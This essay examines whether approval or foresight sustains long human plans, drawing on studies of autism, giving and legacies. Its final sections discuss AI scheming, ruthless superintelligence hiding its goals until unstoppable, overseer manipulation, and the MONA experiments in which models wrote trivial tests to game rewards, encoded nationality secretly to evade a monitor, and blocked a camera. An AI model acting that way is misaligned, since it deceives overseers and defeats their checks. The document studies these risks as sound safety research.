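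Byrnes's theory predicts that being seen can increase or reduce persistence, depending on what the audience values. When classmates can see a student's work, she should persist longer if they admire effort and give up sooner if they look down on it. The effect would not reverse in this way if visibility worked only by providing reminders or feedback.

### An experiment lasting two years

To separate these explanations, researchers could follow people through a two-year evening course, using the college's records of attendance and exam results. Every student would get the same private message each week about whether she had met her study goal. The groups would differ only in what another person, the observer, learned about her:

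| What the observer learns | Who the observer is | What the group would test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Feedback and reminders alone |
| The plan, once, at the start | An employer in the student's field | Whether early approval replaces work |
| Every week's result | An employer in the student's field | Approval together with a useful reputation |
| Every week's result | An eminent person she will never deal with | Approval without a useful reputation |
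| Successes only | An employer in the student's field | Approval with less fear of disapproval |

The observers would receive no payment and send no replies, so they couldn't nag or give advice. Those in the last group also must not know how often to expect a report, because they would then recognise a failure when a report didn't come. After a year, the researchers would stop the reports for a randomly chosen half of the students in each group with weekly reports, and see who finished the course.

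If students care about their reputation only because it is useful, the eminent stranger should not affect how much they study. If approval is rewarding in itself, students with such an observer should study more than those with none, and they should study less when the reports stop. Students who keep studying as much after the reports stop might have formed a habit or still want the qualification.

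The experiment would have to be large. With 549 people, Breza and Chandrasekhar could say only that a monitor probably increased savings by between 5% and 76%. To halve that margin of error, they would have needed about 2,200 people in the same two groups. Five groups of that size would need about 5,500 students.

Byrnes thinks imagined approval is weaker than real approval, so he should expect a real audience to increase persistence. If observers turned out to make no difference, he might argue that imagination had already given everyone the approval they needed, but this would conflict with that expectation.

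## Plans without an audience or a payoff in the planner's lifetime

Experimenters can remove a real audience but not an imagined one, so they can't easily show that anyone persists without approval. Researchers can also study people who seem to care less than most about what others think, or who kept their work secret. The standard account also has difficulty explaining why people work for things that will happen after they die.

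### People who seem to care less about approval

When a reader asked whether sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, Byrnes answered "Basically yes". Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, the standard assessment for roughly the same group, includes a lack of realistic long-term goals among its twenty traits. This seems to support Byrnes's view, because people who get no approval for the first step of a plan should rarely take it.

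Byrnes can't count this as support, though, because he explains it another way. When a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* mentioned the laziness and impulsivity of sociopaths, Byrnes attributed them to chronically low physiological arousal, which also makes people bored and eager for thrills. In his theory, arousal multiplies the reward from approval, so low arousal could weaken both a person's planning and their interest in approval, even if neither affected the other.

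The checklist would be weak evidence anyway, because lacking long-term goals raises a person's score. High scorers will therefore tend to lack such goals by definition. Someone who didn't care about approval but planned decades ahead would score lower and might never count as a psychopath.

Byrnes thinks he has met someone like this, a former boss he describes as a high-functioning sociopath who now heads research at a major American university. He also says that sociopaths can do difficult things, and that approval has more to do with what people want than with how well they get it. If even a few people build long careers with little or no reward from approval, then long plans don't require that reward, however common it is.

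Autism may be a better test, because a lack of goals isn't part of the diagnosis. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011), adults chose whether to donate to charity, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. People without autism agreed to more donations when someone was watching. Autistic people didn't, and The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* reports that if anything they gave slightly less. Both groups did better on an attention test when watched, so the autistic participants hadn't simply failed to notice the observer.

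Caltech, where most of the researchers worked, published an account of the study that describes the step of thinking about what others think of us as "completely lacking" in autistic people. That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten autistic adults and eleven others, the sample reported in Live Science's *Autism Linked with Lack of Concern for Personal Reputation, Study Finds*.

A follow-up with 19 autistic and 20 other adults, *Reputation management* (2013), also found that autistic people gave no more to charity when watched. But some participants could also give money to the observer, and they knew that the observer could later give money to them. Both groups then gave the observer more when watched, although the autistic group's increase was smaller. We would expect this from people who understand that a reputation is useful but don't find approval especially rewarding.

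An observer may not affect other people's giving either. In *Green when seen?*, a preregistered study, participants could give up to €2 to an environmental organisation. They gave an average of €0.51 when observed and €0.52 when not. The margin of error allows for a difference of about €0.20 in either direction.

Byrnes doubts that autistic people lack social drives. One reader had argued that they often make decisions with little regard for social reward, and that people who think this way were behind nearly every great advance, citing Galileo and Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Byrnes replied that autism covers many different things, but more often seems to involve social drives so intense that they become unpleasant. For example, many autistic people strongly dislike eye contact, but a person with no social drives would find looking at someone's eyes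 no more unpleasant than looking at a plant.

If autistic people have intense social drives, it is surprising that an observer made no difference to their giving. Perhaps some find attention so overwhelming that they learn to shut it out. People may also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. According to *Audience effects*, a review of research on being watched, about 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people react more strongly to an audience. But if Byrnes's theory can explain both a strong reaction to an observer and no reaction, these experiments are a weak test of it.

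Charitable giving may be a poor measure of concern for reputation in autistic adults. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced social preferences in autism*, found that 16 autistic adults donated less overall than other people, and that the gap was especially large for charities that help people. Someone who cares less about a charity may also care less about being seen to support it.

These experiments all concern small gifts, and none followed anyone through a long project. Some autistic people have unusually strong interests in narrow subjects and may pursue them for years, but a person who enjoys every hour she spends on railway timetables doesn't need a plan to keep her going. Better evidence against Byrnes would be autistic people who spent years on work they found dull, for a distant goal that nobody they knew admired.

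### Andrew Wiles's secret

In 1986 the mathematician Andrew Wiles set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than three centuries. Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly at home, and hardly anyone except his wife knew until he was close to finishing. He announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. The proof had a serious gap, which he repaired the following year with his former student Richard Taylor.

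Foresight can explain why Wiles started. He had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten, and he had solved enough smaller problems to know what success felt like. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from another conjecture, which gave Wiles a possible route, although nobody knew how to prove that conjecture. Suppose that a proof was worth 1,000 to him, that he gave himself a 10% chance of finding one in seven years, and that he discounted by 5% a year. The attempt was then worth about 70. If his usual research was worth 10 a year, seven years of it were worth about 60, so he should have attempted the proof. At a 5% chance he should have continued his usual research, though a different value for the proof could change either answer.

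Personal rules can also work in private. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who breaks a rule loses faith in himself because he remembers the lapse, whether or not anyone else finds out. Wiles gave up research unrelated to Fermat, which is a clear rule and easy to check. But such a rule would have kept him working on any problem he had chosen, so it can't explain why he chose this one.

Enjoyment probably explains more of Wiles's persistence than a sense of progress does. He later compared the work to exploring a dark mansion, where he stumbled around one room for months before finding the light switch. In the momentum model that Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted to their token game, a goal becomes more attractive as the fraction completed rises. Wiles could not know what fraction of the proof he had completed, because nobody knew how many stages it would require.

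Secrecy is harder to explain if approval is the reward for each step. Wiles could have enjoyed his colleagues' admiration by telling them about each advance, but he gave that up for years. He may have expected far more admiration if he surprised everyone with a finished proof. In that case, approval was part of what made the goal attractive, and foresight kept him working towards it. On an ordinary working day, he had only his wife's approval and whatever approval he could imagine, and Byrnes thinks imagined approval is much weaker than real approval.

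After the gap came to light, Wiles had the attention of mathematicians everywhere, and he later said that he disliked working so publicly. We would expect this of someone who mainly enjoyed the mathematics, but by then the attention also brought a risk of public failure, so his dislike doesn't show that he was indifferent to praise.

Wiles is only one person, and Byrnes excludes most successful scientists from his claim about the median human. We also know about Wiles because he succeeded. People who work in secret and give up rarely tell anyone, so Wiles's case can't show how often people persist without an audience.

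The idea that imagined approval sustains private projects can be tested if its defenders specify the imagined audience in advance, even though nobody can prove that Wiles wasn't picturing applause. Researchers could ask people with private projects whose opinions matter to them, then see how they respond when they learn what those people think of the project. Suppose a mathematician in Wiles's position discovered that the colleagues he most admired considered his problem a curiosity. If imagined approval from them was keeping him going, he should lose enthusiasm even if he still thought the problem was important. If he stayed just as enthusiastic, a defender who then named another audience would be changing the prediction after seeing the result.

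### Outcomes after death

Wiles lived to enjoy his success, but many people work for outcomes they know they will not live to see. The sum of discounted rewards excludes these outcomes because it ends when the person dies. Raising the discount factor, even to γ = 1, gives more weight to the last years of life but none to the years after death.

Suppose a woman of 80 is considering planting walnut trees that will take 40 years to mature. Planting them takes 10 units of effort, and she will not live to eat the walnuts. If only her own future rewards count, and the trees bring her no reward while she is alive, she should not plant them.

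One reply is that she gets a reward while she is alive, because she enjoys thinking about the trees. Another is that she values the trees themselves, whether or not she is there to see them. The table compares the two replies, using a discount factor of 0.95 per year. For the first, we assume that thinking about the trees gives her 2 units of pleasure each year, starting now, and for the second, that the mature trees are worth 100 to her.

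| Why the trees matter to her | Value with 10 years to live | Value with 3 years to live |
|---|---|---|
| She will eat the walnuts | 0 | 0 |
| She enjoys thinking about them | 16.1 | 5.7 |
| She values the trees themselves | 12.9 | 12.9 |

If she has ten years to live, the pleasure of thinking about the trees is enough reason to plant them, and so is the value of the trees themselves. With only three years left, the pleasure no longer justifies the effort, but the value of the trees hasn't changed. If people worked on posthumous projects only for present satisfaction, they should put in less effort as death approaches. This would be difficult to test because dying people may also think about the future more often and more vividly.

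If the woman wanted only the present satisfaction of thinking about the trees, she would be just as happy with a pill that made her falsely believe she had planted them, and she wouldn't have to dig. Most people would probably refuse the pill. The thought seems to please her because she cares about the trees, so the pleasure can't be the whole reason she cares.

The second reply fits more easily with planning by simulation. The woman has enjoyed watching her grandchildren eat walnuts, so she has learned to value that sort of scene. When she imagines the field in 40 years, she values it for its familiar features, and her own absence doesn't lower that value.

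If her value function is meant to forecast her own rewards, this is a mistake, since the correct forecast for any time after her death is zero. Experience can never correct it, because temporal-difference learning lowers a value when the expected reward fails to arrive, and by then she will no longer be learning. Natural selection is unlikely to correct it either, since people who provide for their grandchildren leave more descendants.

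Yet the woman wouldn't think she had made a mistake, because she never expected to enjoy the walnuts. In the kind of planning agent Byrnes usually has in mind, reward creates desires, which then guide the agent's plans. Those desires can be about the future state of the world rather than about receiving more reward. On this view, her past rewards explain why she wants the trees, but she isn't planting them to get another reward.

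This also makes posthumous plans possible under Byrnes's own rule that an act can serve an end the person consciously has in mind. He could still say that imagined approval makes the plan attractive enough to begin. Adam Smith noticed that people had thrown away their lives for a fame they could never enjoy, and he thought they did so because they had enjoyed imagining it beforehand. The woman may likewise picture her grandchildren thanking her. But that pleasure also ends when she dies, so it should weaken as a motive in the same way as any other present satisfaction.

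### Bequests and legacies

People leave some money to heirs by accident, so the size of an estate is weaker evidence than it seems that its owner cared about what would happen after he died. A retired man with $300,000 who spends $20,000 a year and dies after ten years will leave $100,000, ignoring interest, even if he cares about nobody. He kept the money in case he lived to 95. His will is better evidence of his wishes, because he chose who would get the money.

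Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) studied that choice in four experiments with 3,656 people. Participants who were prompted to consider how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to causes that benefit society as a whole. People usually associate legacy with family, so the prompt seems to have widened the group they had in mind. The result concerns who should benefit from the wealth, and we can't infer from it how much of people's saving is meant for heirs in the first place.

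Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested whether thinking about a legacy makes people give more. They recruited 312 Americans online and randomly chose some of them to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and could donate part of a bonus to an environmental charity. Essay writers gave an average of $3.34 and the others $2.31. Among the writers, 70% donated, compared with 61% of the others.

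The essay clearly had some effect, but thoughts of being remembered may not have caused it. The instructions also asked people to think about how they would benefit future generations, for example by teaching skills. Since the comparison group wrote no essay, an essay about kindness to strangers might have worked just as well. Zaval and colleagues found only weak evidence that a stronger wish to leave a legacy explained the larger donations. They also measured donations within minutes of the essay, so the result doesn't show that such thoughts can sustain a project for decades.

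In follow-up experiments, reminders of legacy seemed to change behaviour only when people felt they had some control over the outcome. That makes sense if people want to affect the future. It is less obvious why control would matter to people who only want to enjoy the thought of being remembered, although they may enjoy it less when they find it hard to believe.

People may also provide for later generations to avoid feeling bad now. *Leaving a legacy* reports that people felt more guilt and shame, and became more concerned about their legacy, when allocating burdens to future generations than when allocating benefits. Someone who cleans up a polluted field before she dies could be escaping that guilt, and she would feel the relief in her own lifetime.

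The psychologist Stylianos Syropoulos has tried to separate the wish to be remembered from the wish to do good. In *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, an interview with Vail (2022), he describes asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I don't want my name to be forgotten after my death" and "It is important to me that my actions help future people". He and his colleagues compared the answers with people's environmental behaviour. Those who wanted to help future people did more for the environment whether or not others could see it, while those who wanted to be remembered did more when others could see it and less when they couldn't.

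This counts somewhat against the idea that an imagined audience can replace a real one. People who dread being forgotten should be especially likely to imagine future generations admiring them, but they didn't do more when nobody was watching. The findings are only correlations, though, and people who say they want to help others may be describing how they would like to be seen.

Syropoulos counts anonymous donations and teaching schoolchildren among the things people do to help the future without expecting anyone to remember their names. He thinks these acts also ease people's worries about their own death, so he doesn't quite call them altruism. If he is right, even an anonymous donor benefits from her gift while she is alive, without needing anyone's approval.

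## What each account predicts of artificial agents

The woman who plants walnut trees has a goal that extends past the last reward she will receive. Artificial agents might also acquire such goals, because the goals a system learns can extend beyond the period over which engineers reward it.

### How far training looks and how far goals reach

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. Part of his answer depends on what counts as an episode. Engineers usually mean a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. Carlsmith is more interested in the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training punishes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, since nothing that happens later can affect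 the training.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 can further shorten the period over which rewards count. At γ = 1, every reward in the episode counts in full and rewards after it don't count, so the episode's length sets the limit. An agent trained this way on one-hour tasks learns to value a reward at the end of the hour as much as one at the start, but nothing in its training teaches it to value rewards the next day.

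Engineers can misjudge where the limit lies. Carlsmith describes a test in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Always giving would bring 10 units a day instead of 1, but if each day is a separate episode, the agent should learn to take. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents trained by one common method learned to take. But under some settings of Q-learning, which stores a learned value for each action, agents gave almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards from later episodes.

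A system can acquire a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it, even if engineers know exactly how long that period is. Carlsmith imagines rewarding a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to pursue coins for the next ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals produce the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, and training might produce the longer-term goal because it is simpler. Some people care about the effects of their actions in a trillion years, even though evolution can't have selected them for effects that distant, since it has only been running for a few billion years.

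But training that doesn't penalise long-term goals doesn't necessarily favour them. The system could ignore everything after the ten minutes without losing reward. A system with a longer-term goal may even earn less. Suppose the system can collect 10 coins by hand, or spend the ten minutes building a machine that will make 1,000 coins tomorrow. If its goal is to get coins over all time, it will build the machine and get no reward, and training will make that choice less likely.

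The longer goal could survive if such opportunities never came up, or if training was too weak to remove it. It could also survive if the system understood its training and collected coins in order to gain power later, which is what Carlsmith means by *scheming*. Scheming requires a much better understanding of its situation than collecting coins does.

Engineers may also want their systems to have long-term goals. A company can't wait ten years before rewarding each decision, so it may reward a system now for decisions that its managers expect to be profitable later. If the managers are good judges, the system that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. The grandmother who beamed at a ten-year-old's plan to become a doctor may have encouraged a long-term goal in the same way, by rewarding the plan years before it could be carried out.

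### Byrnes's forecast

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with such goals to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves them, unless researchers find a way to prevent it. An ASI is a system far more capable than people.

He starts by asking how a machine could build a successful company or invent a new science, since random actions would almost never achieve either. He thinks only two methods work in practice. The machine can search for actions that achieve its goals, or it can copy what skilled people do.

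Byrnes thinks the first method makes a machine ruthless by default, because the search will use any means that works. A machine meant to make someone happy might drug them. If its designers tell it that lying is bad, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects that the robot will come to want to be seen following the rules, and will break them when nobody is looking.

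Byrnes argues that people are different because Approval Reward responds to what they are thinking, so a student who considers cheating can feel ashamed before she has done anything. Nearly all reward functions in AI research respond only to an agent's actions and their results. Byrnes says that researchers don't know how to build the human kind, and that it might not work the same way in a machine that didn't grow up with a human body in a human society. He therefore considers human restraint a poor guide to how such machines would behave.

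Byrnes's forecast depends on his claim that approval and sympathy are what stop people from harming others in pursuit of their plans. Experiments on whether people save more when a neighbour is watching provide little evidence about that claim. The forecast doesn't depend on his other claim, that approval motivates almost every first step of a human plan. He expects machines without Approval Reward to pursue distant ends, so he must think foresight is enough for them. If foresight is often enough for people too, such machines become easier to imagine.

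One reader objected that humans are our only example of general intelligence and are mostly kind to one another. The reader added that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their feelings very well, and that this understanding perhaps tends to come with empathy. Byrnes replied that about 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, and that ordinary people have often used their understanding of others to hurt them, as torturers do when they rely on knowing that their victims have feelings. His examples show that people can understand others' feelings without compassion, but they less clearly show that a machine would lack compassion by default.

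### What language models learn from people

Byrnes makes an exception for language models, which first learn to predict text that people have written. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities, and some approval-seeking behaviour, from imitating people. He considers them potentially safe because of this reliance on imitation, which also makes him doubt that they can become superintelligent.

A reader of *6 reasons* offered a more detailed version of this idea. A model trained only on human text readily continues a passage as someone who cares about approval, because so many of the people who wrote the text cared about it. Developers then often train models on human ratings, which rewards approval almost directly. The reader warned that too much of this training produces flattery, and that reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as improving reasoning, won't automatically preserve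 the concern for approval. Byrnes mostly agreed.

A more optimistic possibility came up in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, and it might produce capable planners that keep human-like goals because they started by imitating humans.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, in the hope that they will develop new sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up, so he thinks they would have to select ideas by what those ideas achieved. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute what the models had learned from people.

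To see how fast that could happen, suppose that each century of selection replaced 10% of what remained of the models' learning from people. About 35% would be left after ten centuries and 0.003% after a hundred. But selection by results mainly removes traits that hinder results. If honesty helped the models work together, it could last much longer than their taste in poetry. Byrnes needs to show that restraint would usually be a handicap in the sealed world, and the thought experiment doesn't.

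The reader also asked why a good enough imitator couldn't copy how people invent things, including the social instincts that guide them. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person both before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doubts it can imitate how the person changes during that month well enough to teach itself a completely different subject.

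This claim is easier to test than most of the others. A reader commenting on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which Byrnes published in March 2026, noted that the language model GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Byrnes accepts that language models can go a little beyond what people have done, so one solved problem doesn't refute him. It would count more against his claim if models repeatedly used their own discoveries to make further ones without becoming more ruthless.

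### Customers and other agents

Some of Byrnes's readers expect outside pressure to restrain agents. One argued that frightening systems make bad products because companies want software they can predict and control, and even a 1% chance of severe failure would deter many of them.

Byrnes replied that a clever agent with dangerous goals would behave well until nobody could stop it, just as people planning a coup don't announce it. He also thinks companies could profit from an agent they knew to be misaligned, at least until it became powerful enough to take over. He adds that researchers like to build impressive things whether or not those things make money, and gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play games.

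The reader thought that making products reliable would solve much of the problem. Byrnes thinks reliability could make it worse, because agents plotting against people are less dangerous when they are unreliable. Who is right depends partly on how far ahead the agents' goals reach. According to *Scheming AIs*, experimenters can expose an agent that cares only about reward in the current episode by openly rewarding bad behaviour and seeing what it does. An agent with longer-term goals has a reason to hide them. Customers should therefore be good at weeding out the first kind of agent but much worse with the second.

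Another reader suggested that agents could restrain each other, because an agent that needs partners has to protect its reputation whether or not it enjoys approval. Byrnes accepts that this will sometimes work, just as an agent with no innate fear of heights would still keep away from cliffs because falling off one would ruin its plans. But he expects a smart agent to notice when good behaviour has stopped being useful.

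Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from every honest deal and can cheat once for 20 units, after which nobody will deal with it again. With 15 deals left, cheating at once brings 20 units, while 14 honest deals followed by cheating on the last bring 34. An agent that doesn't discount will therefore stay honest until the final deal and then cheat, like the weak-willed student who gives in on the last Friday because she has no later Fridays to protect. An agent that took pride in honesty might stay honest to the end.

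The example assumes that the agent knows how many deals remain. If it always expected many more, concern for its reputation would keep it honest for longer. Byrnes worries about agents that become powerful enough not to need partners, whose last useful deal could therefore come soon. He thinks human institutions survive because something like 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms as ends in themselves. He expects that share to be zero among the machines he has in mind.

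### Agents that act on approval

Engineers could try to give machines something like the human concern for approval. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* proposes one way to do this. An agent called Arthur takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Arthur can estimate how Hugh would rate an action if Hugh had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and even the benefit of hindsight.

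Christiano thinks such an agent could become much smarter than its overseer. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and each reflects what Hugh would conclude after careful thought, together they could achieve something Hugh never could alone. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or help him design a better one for Arthur's successor.

An overseer might have helped with the simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect bonuses. Its designers didn't foresee this behavior, but anyone who watched the bicycle turn away from the goal could have disapproved. If an overseer's approval guides the agent, the designer doesn't have to list in advance everything that could go wrong.

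The obvious danger is that Arthur will learn to manipulate Hugh. In his March 2026 essay, Byrnes discusses a possible solution suggested by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the ratings Hugh will give in the future has a reason to brainwash him. But if an agent evaluates its plans by Hugh's present judgement, a plan to brainwash him should get a low rating, because Hugh doesn't want that.

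Byrnes thinks human pride already works like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh to think he is honest, but he doesn't want to trick Hugh into thinking so. As soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh disapproving, even if Hugh would never find out.

Byrnes sees two difficulties in copying this. A person considers several plans a second, so a human overseer couldn't check every plan a machine considers. The machine would need a learned substitute for Hugh, which might approve of things the real Hugh would hate. The substitute would also be unreliable at judging plans that used physics Hugh had never heard of. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either problem.

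### Rewarding each step by someone else's foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method based on approval. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. These are harder for an overseer to spot because each step can look harmless.

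In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the action that maximizes

r + γV(next)

MONA removes the second term, which is the same as setting γ = 0. In its place, the overseer adds an approval reward, A, for how much the action seems to improve future prospects, so the agent maximizes

r + A

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent looks only one step ahead, so all the foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer.

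A medical student with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward. A party tonight is worth 6 to her and an evening of chemistry is worth −1, so she goes to the party. If a teacher's approval adds 10 to the evening of chemistry, studying is worth 9 and she stays in. She needn't care about being a doctor, as long as the teacher knows where chemistry leads. This is close to what Byrnes says happens in people. The example shows that a completely impatient agent could follow a fifteen-year plan if someone approved of every step, though it doesn't show that people are that impatient.

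The overseer's approval resembles the safe bonuses used in reward shaping, but those bonuses cancel only if an agent adds them up over the whole route. A MONA agent never adds up approval this way, so the overseer's forecast determines which steps it learns to take. The agent would choose as well as the best ordinary planner if the overseer could forecast perfectly, but it will learn to skip chemistry if the overseer thinks chemistry is useless for medicine.

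In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests that a solution should pass, then wrote the solution. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well.

Suppose that an agent earns 1 for writing correct tests, whether thorough or trivial, and another 1 if its solution then passes them. Its solution passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Writing thorough tests then leads to an average total of 1.6 and writing trivial ones to 2, so an ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests. A MONA agent ignores the later reward for passing. If the overseer adds 0.5 for thorough tests, the MONA agent earns 1.5 for writing them and 1 for writing trivial ones, so it writes thorough tests.

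Over ten training runs per method, the model trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high rewards in training but did badly on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote much better programs.

In the second experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them, while a monitor checked that the rewritten versions didn't mention the applicant's nationality. Nationality affected whether a loan would do well, so the model could score higher by including it in the rewrite. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in a secret code. In the third experiment, an agent moved blocks around a small grid under a camera, and could score twice by blocking the camera's view first. Farquhar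 and colleagues found that MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three settings.

The experiments are good evidence that MONA can do this when researchers know which hack to look for. They are weaker evidence about long plans, because the language models took only two steps and the grid environment was very simple. Results depended on the quality of the overseer's foresight, though even noisy foresight could work well.

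The overseer also has to approve of an action before seeing how it turns out. If she praises tests only after the program has passed them, trivial tests will earn praise, and the agent will have a reason to write them again. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacks could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though the agent still looked only one step ahead.

### What approval can't fix

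MONA may make agents less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to predict the move's value would probably have given it a low rating, so a MONA agent wouldn't have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up strategies people can't understand, including good ones. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think the risks it guards against are still limited.

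MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step. If a chatbot earns approval by telling people what they want to hear, it has a reason to flatter them even if it considers only the next reply. The theory behind the method predicts this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. Letting the agent explain its actions could help an overseer judge them, but it also gives the agent more chances to mislead her.

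People who act for approval face the same temptation. A student whose professor reads a weekly report on her progress can study harder or write a more flattering report. The monitors in the Indian savings experiment were harder to fool, because surveyors checked the savers' passbooks.

Rewarding an agent one step at a time also doesn't guarantee that its goals will be short-term. Carlsmith points out that if an overseer predicts the future well, feedback she gives today can have nearly the same effect as feedback given once the results are known. An agent that gets approval for thousands of steps towards a distant outcome might come to pursue the outcome itself. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes one incentive for multi-step hacks, and they say an agent could still attempt such hacks if it had acquired a character that inclined it to.

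### Testing the accounts on machines

An engineer can build an artificial agent whose reward has nothing to do with approval and test whether it still carries out long plans. This experiment is impossible with people, because nobody can stop a student from imagining her aunt's approval. The agent would have to learn without human text, since otherwise it might carry out long plans only by imitating people who care about approval.

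Imitation also makes it difficult to measure how patient a language model is. Researchers could offer it the choice between $500 now and $550 in a year, but people have written a great deal about such choices. A model that takes the $500 may be repeating what people tend to say, which wouldn't tell us whether it would abandon a long programming job for a quicker reward. If it did stop halfway through the job, it might have lost track of its instructions. Reminding some agents of the goal and not others would help separate forgetting from impatience.

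Researchers could learn more by changing the task. They could remove the feedback an agent gets along the way, make the task longer, or give it a goal it has never reached before. An agent that has learned to get approval may carry on for a while after the approval stops, just as a trained animal may keep working for a while without food, so the experiment would have to continue long enough for learned values to change. The table gives what each account would lead us to expect if it described the agent's main source of motivation:

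| Source of motivation | No feedback along the way | A longer task | A goal new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value without planning | A trained agent continues at first, but a new one learns slowly | It needs more practice, and a discount factor closer to 1 | It makes little progress unless the goal resembles a familiar one |
| Planning with a model | It continues if its model is accurate | Errors in the model build up, and discounting can make the goal not worth pursuing | It can begin at once if it knows the route and can judge the goal by familiar features |
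| Personal rules | It continues if it can remember its own lapses | Rules work while many similar choices remain, and weaken near the end | Rules protect the goal once the agent has adopted it, but don't supply it |
| Approval | Effort falls if approval stops too, unless imagined approval replaces it | It continues for as long as each step earns approval | It begins if someone it wants to please approves of the goal |
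| Progress | Effort falls if it can't tell how far it has got | Each step completes a smaller fraction of the task, so early effort is weaker | It has no progress to build on, so something else must start it |
| Enjoyment of the work | It continues while the work stays interesting | It stops when the work becomes repetitive | It begins if the first steps are enjoyable, whatever the goal |
| Anticipation | It continues while it still expects to succeed | The pleasure is weaker at the start, when the goal is far away | It begins only if it can picture the goal vividly |
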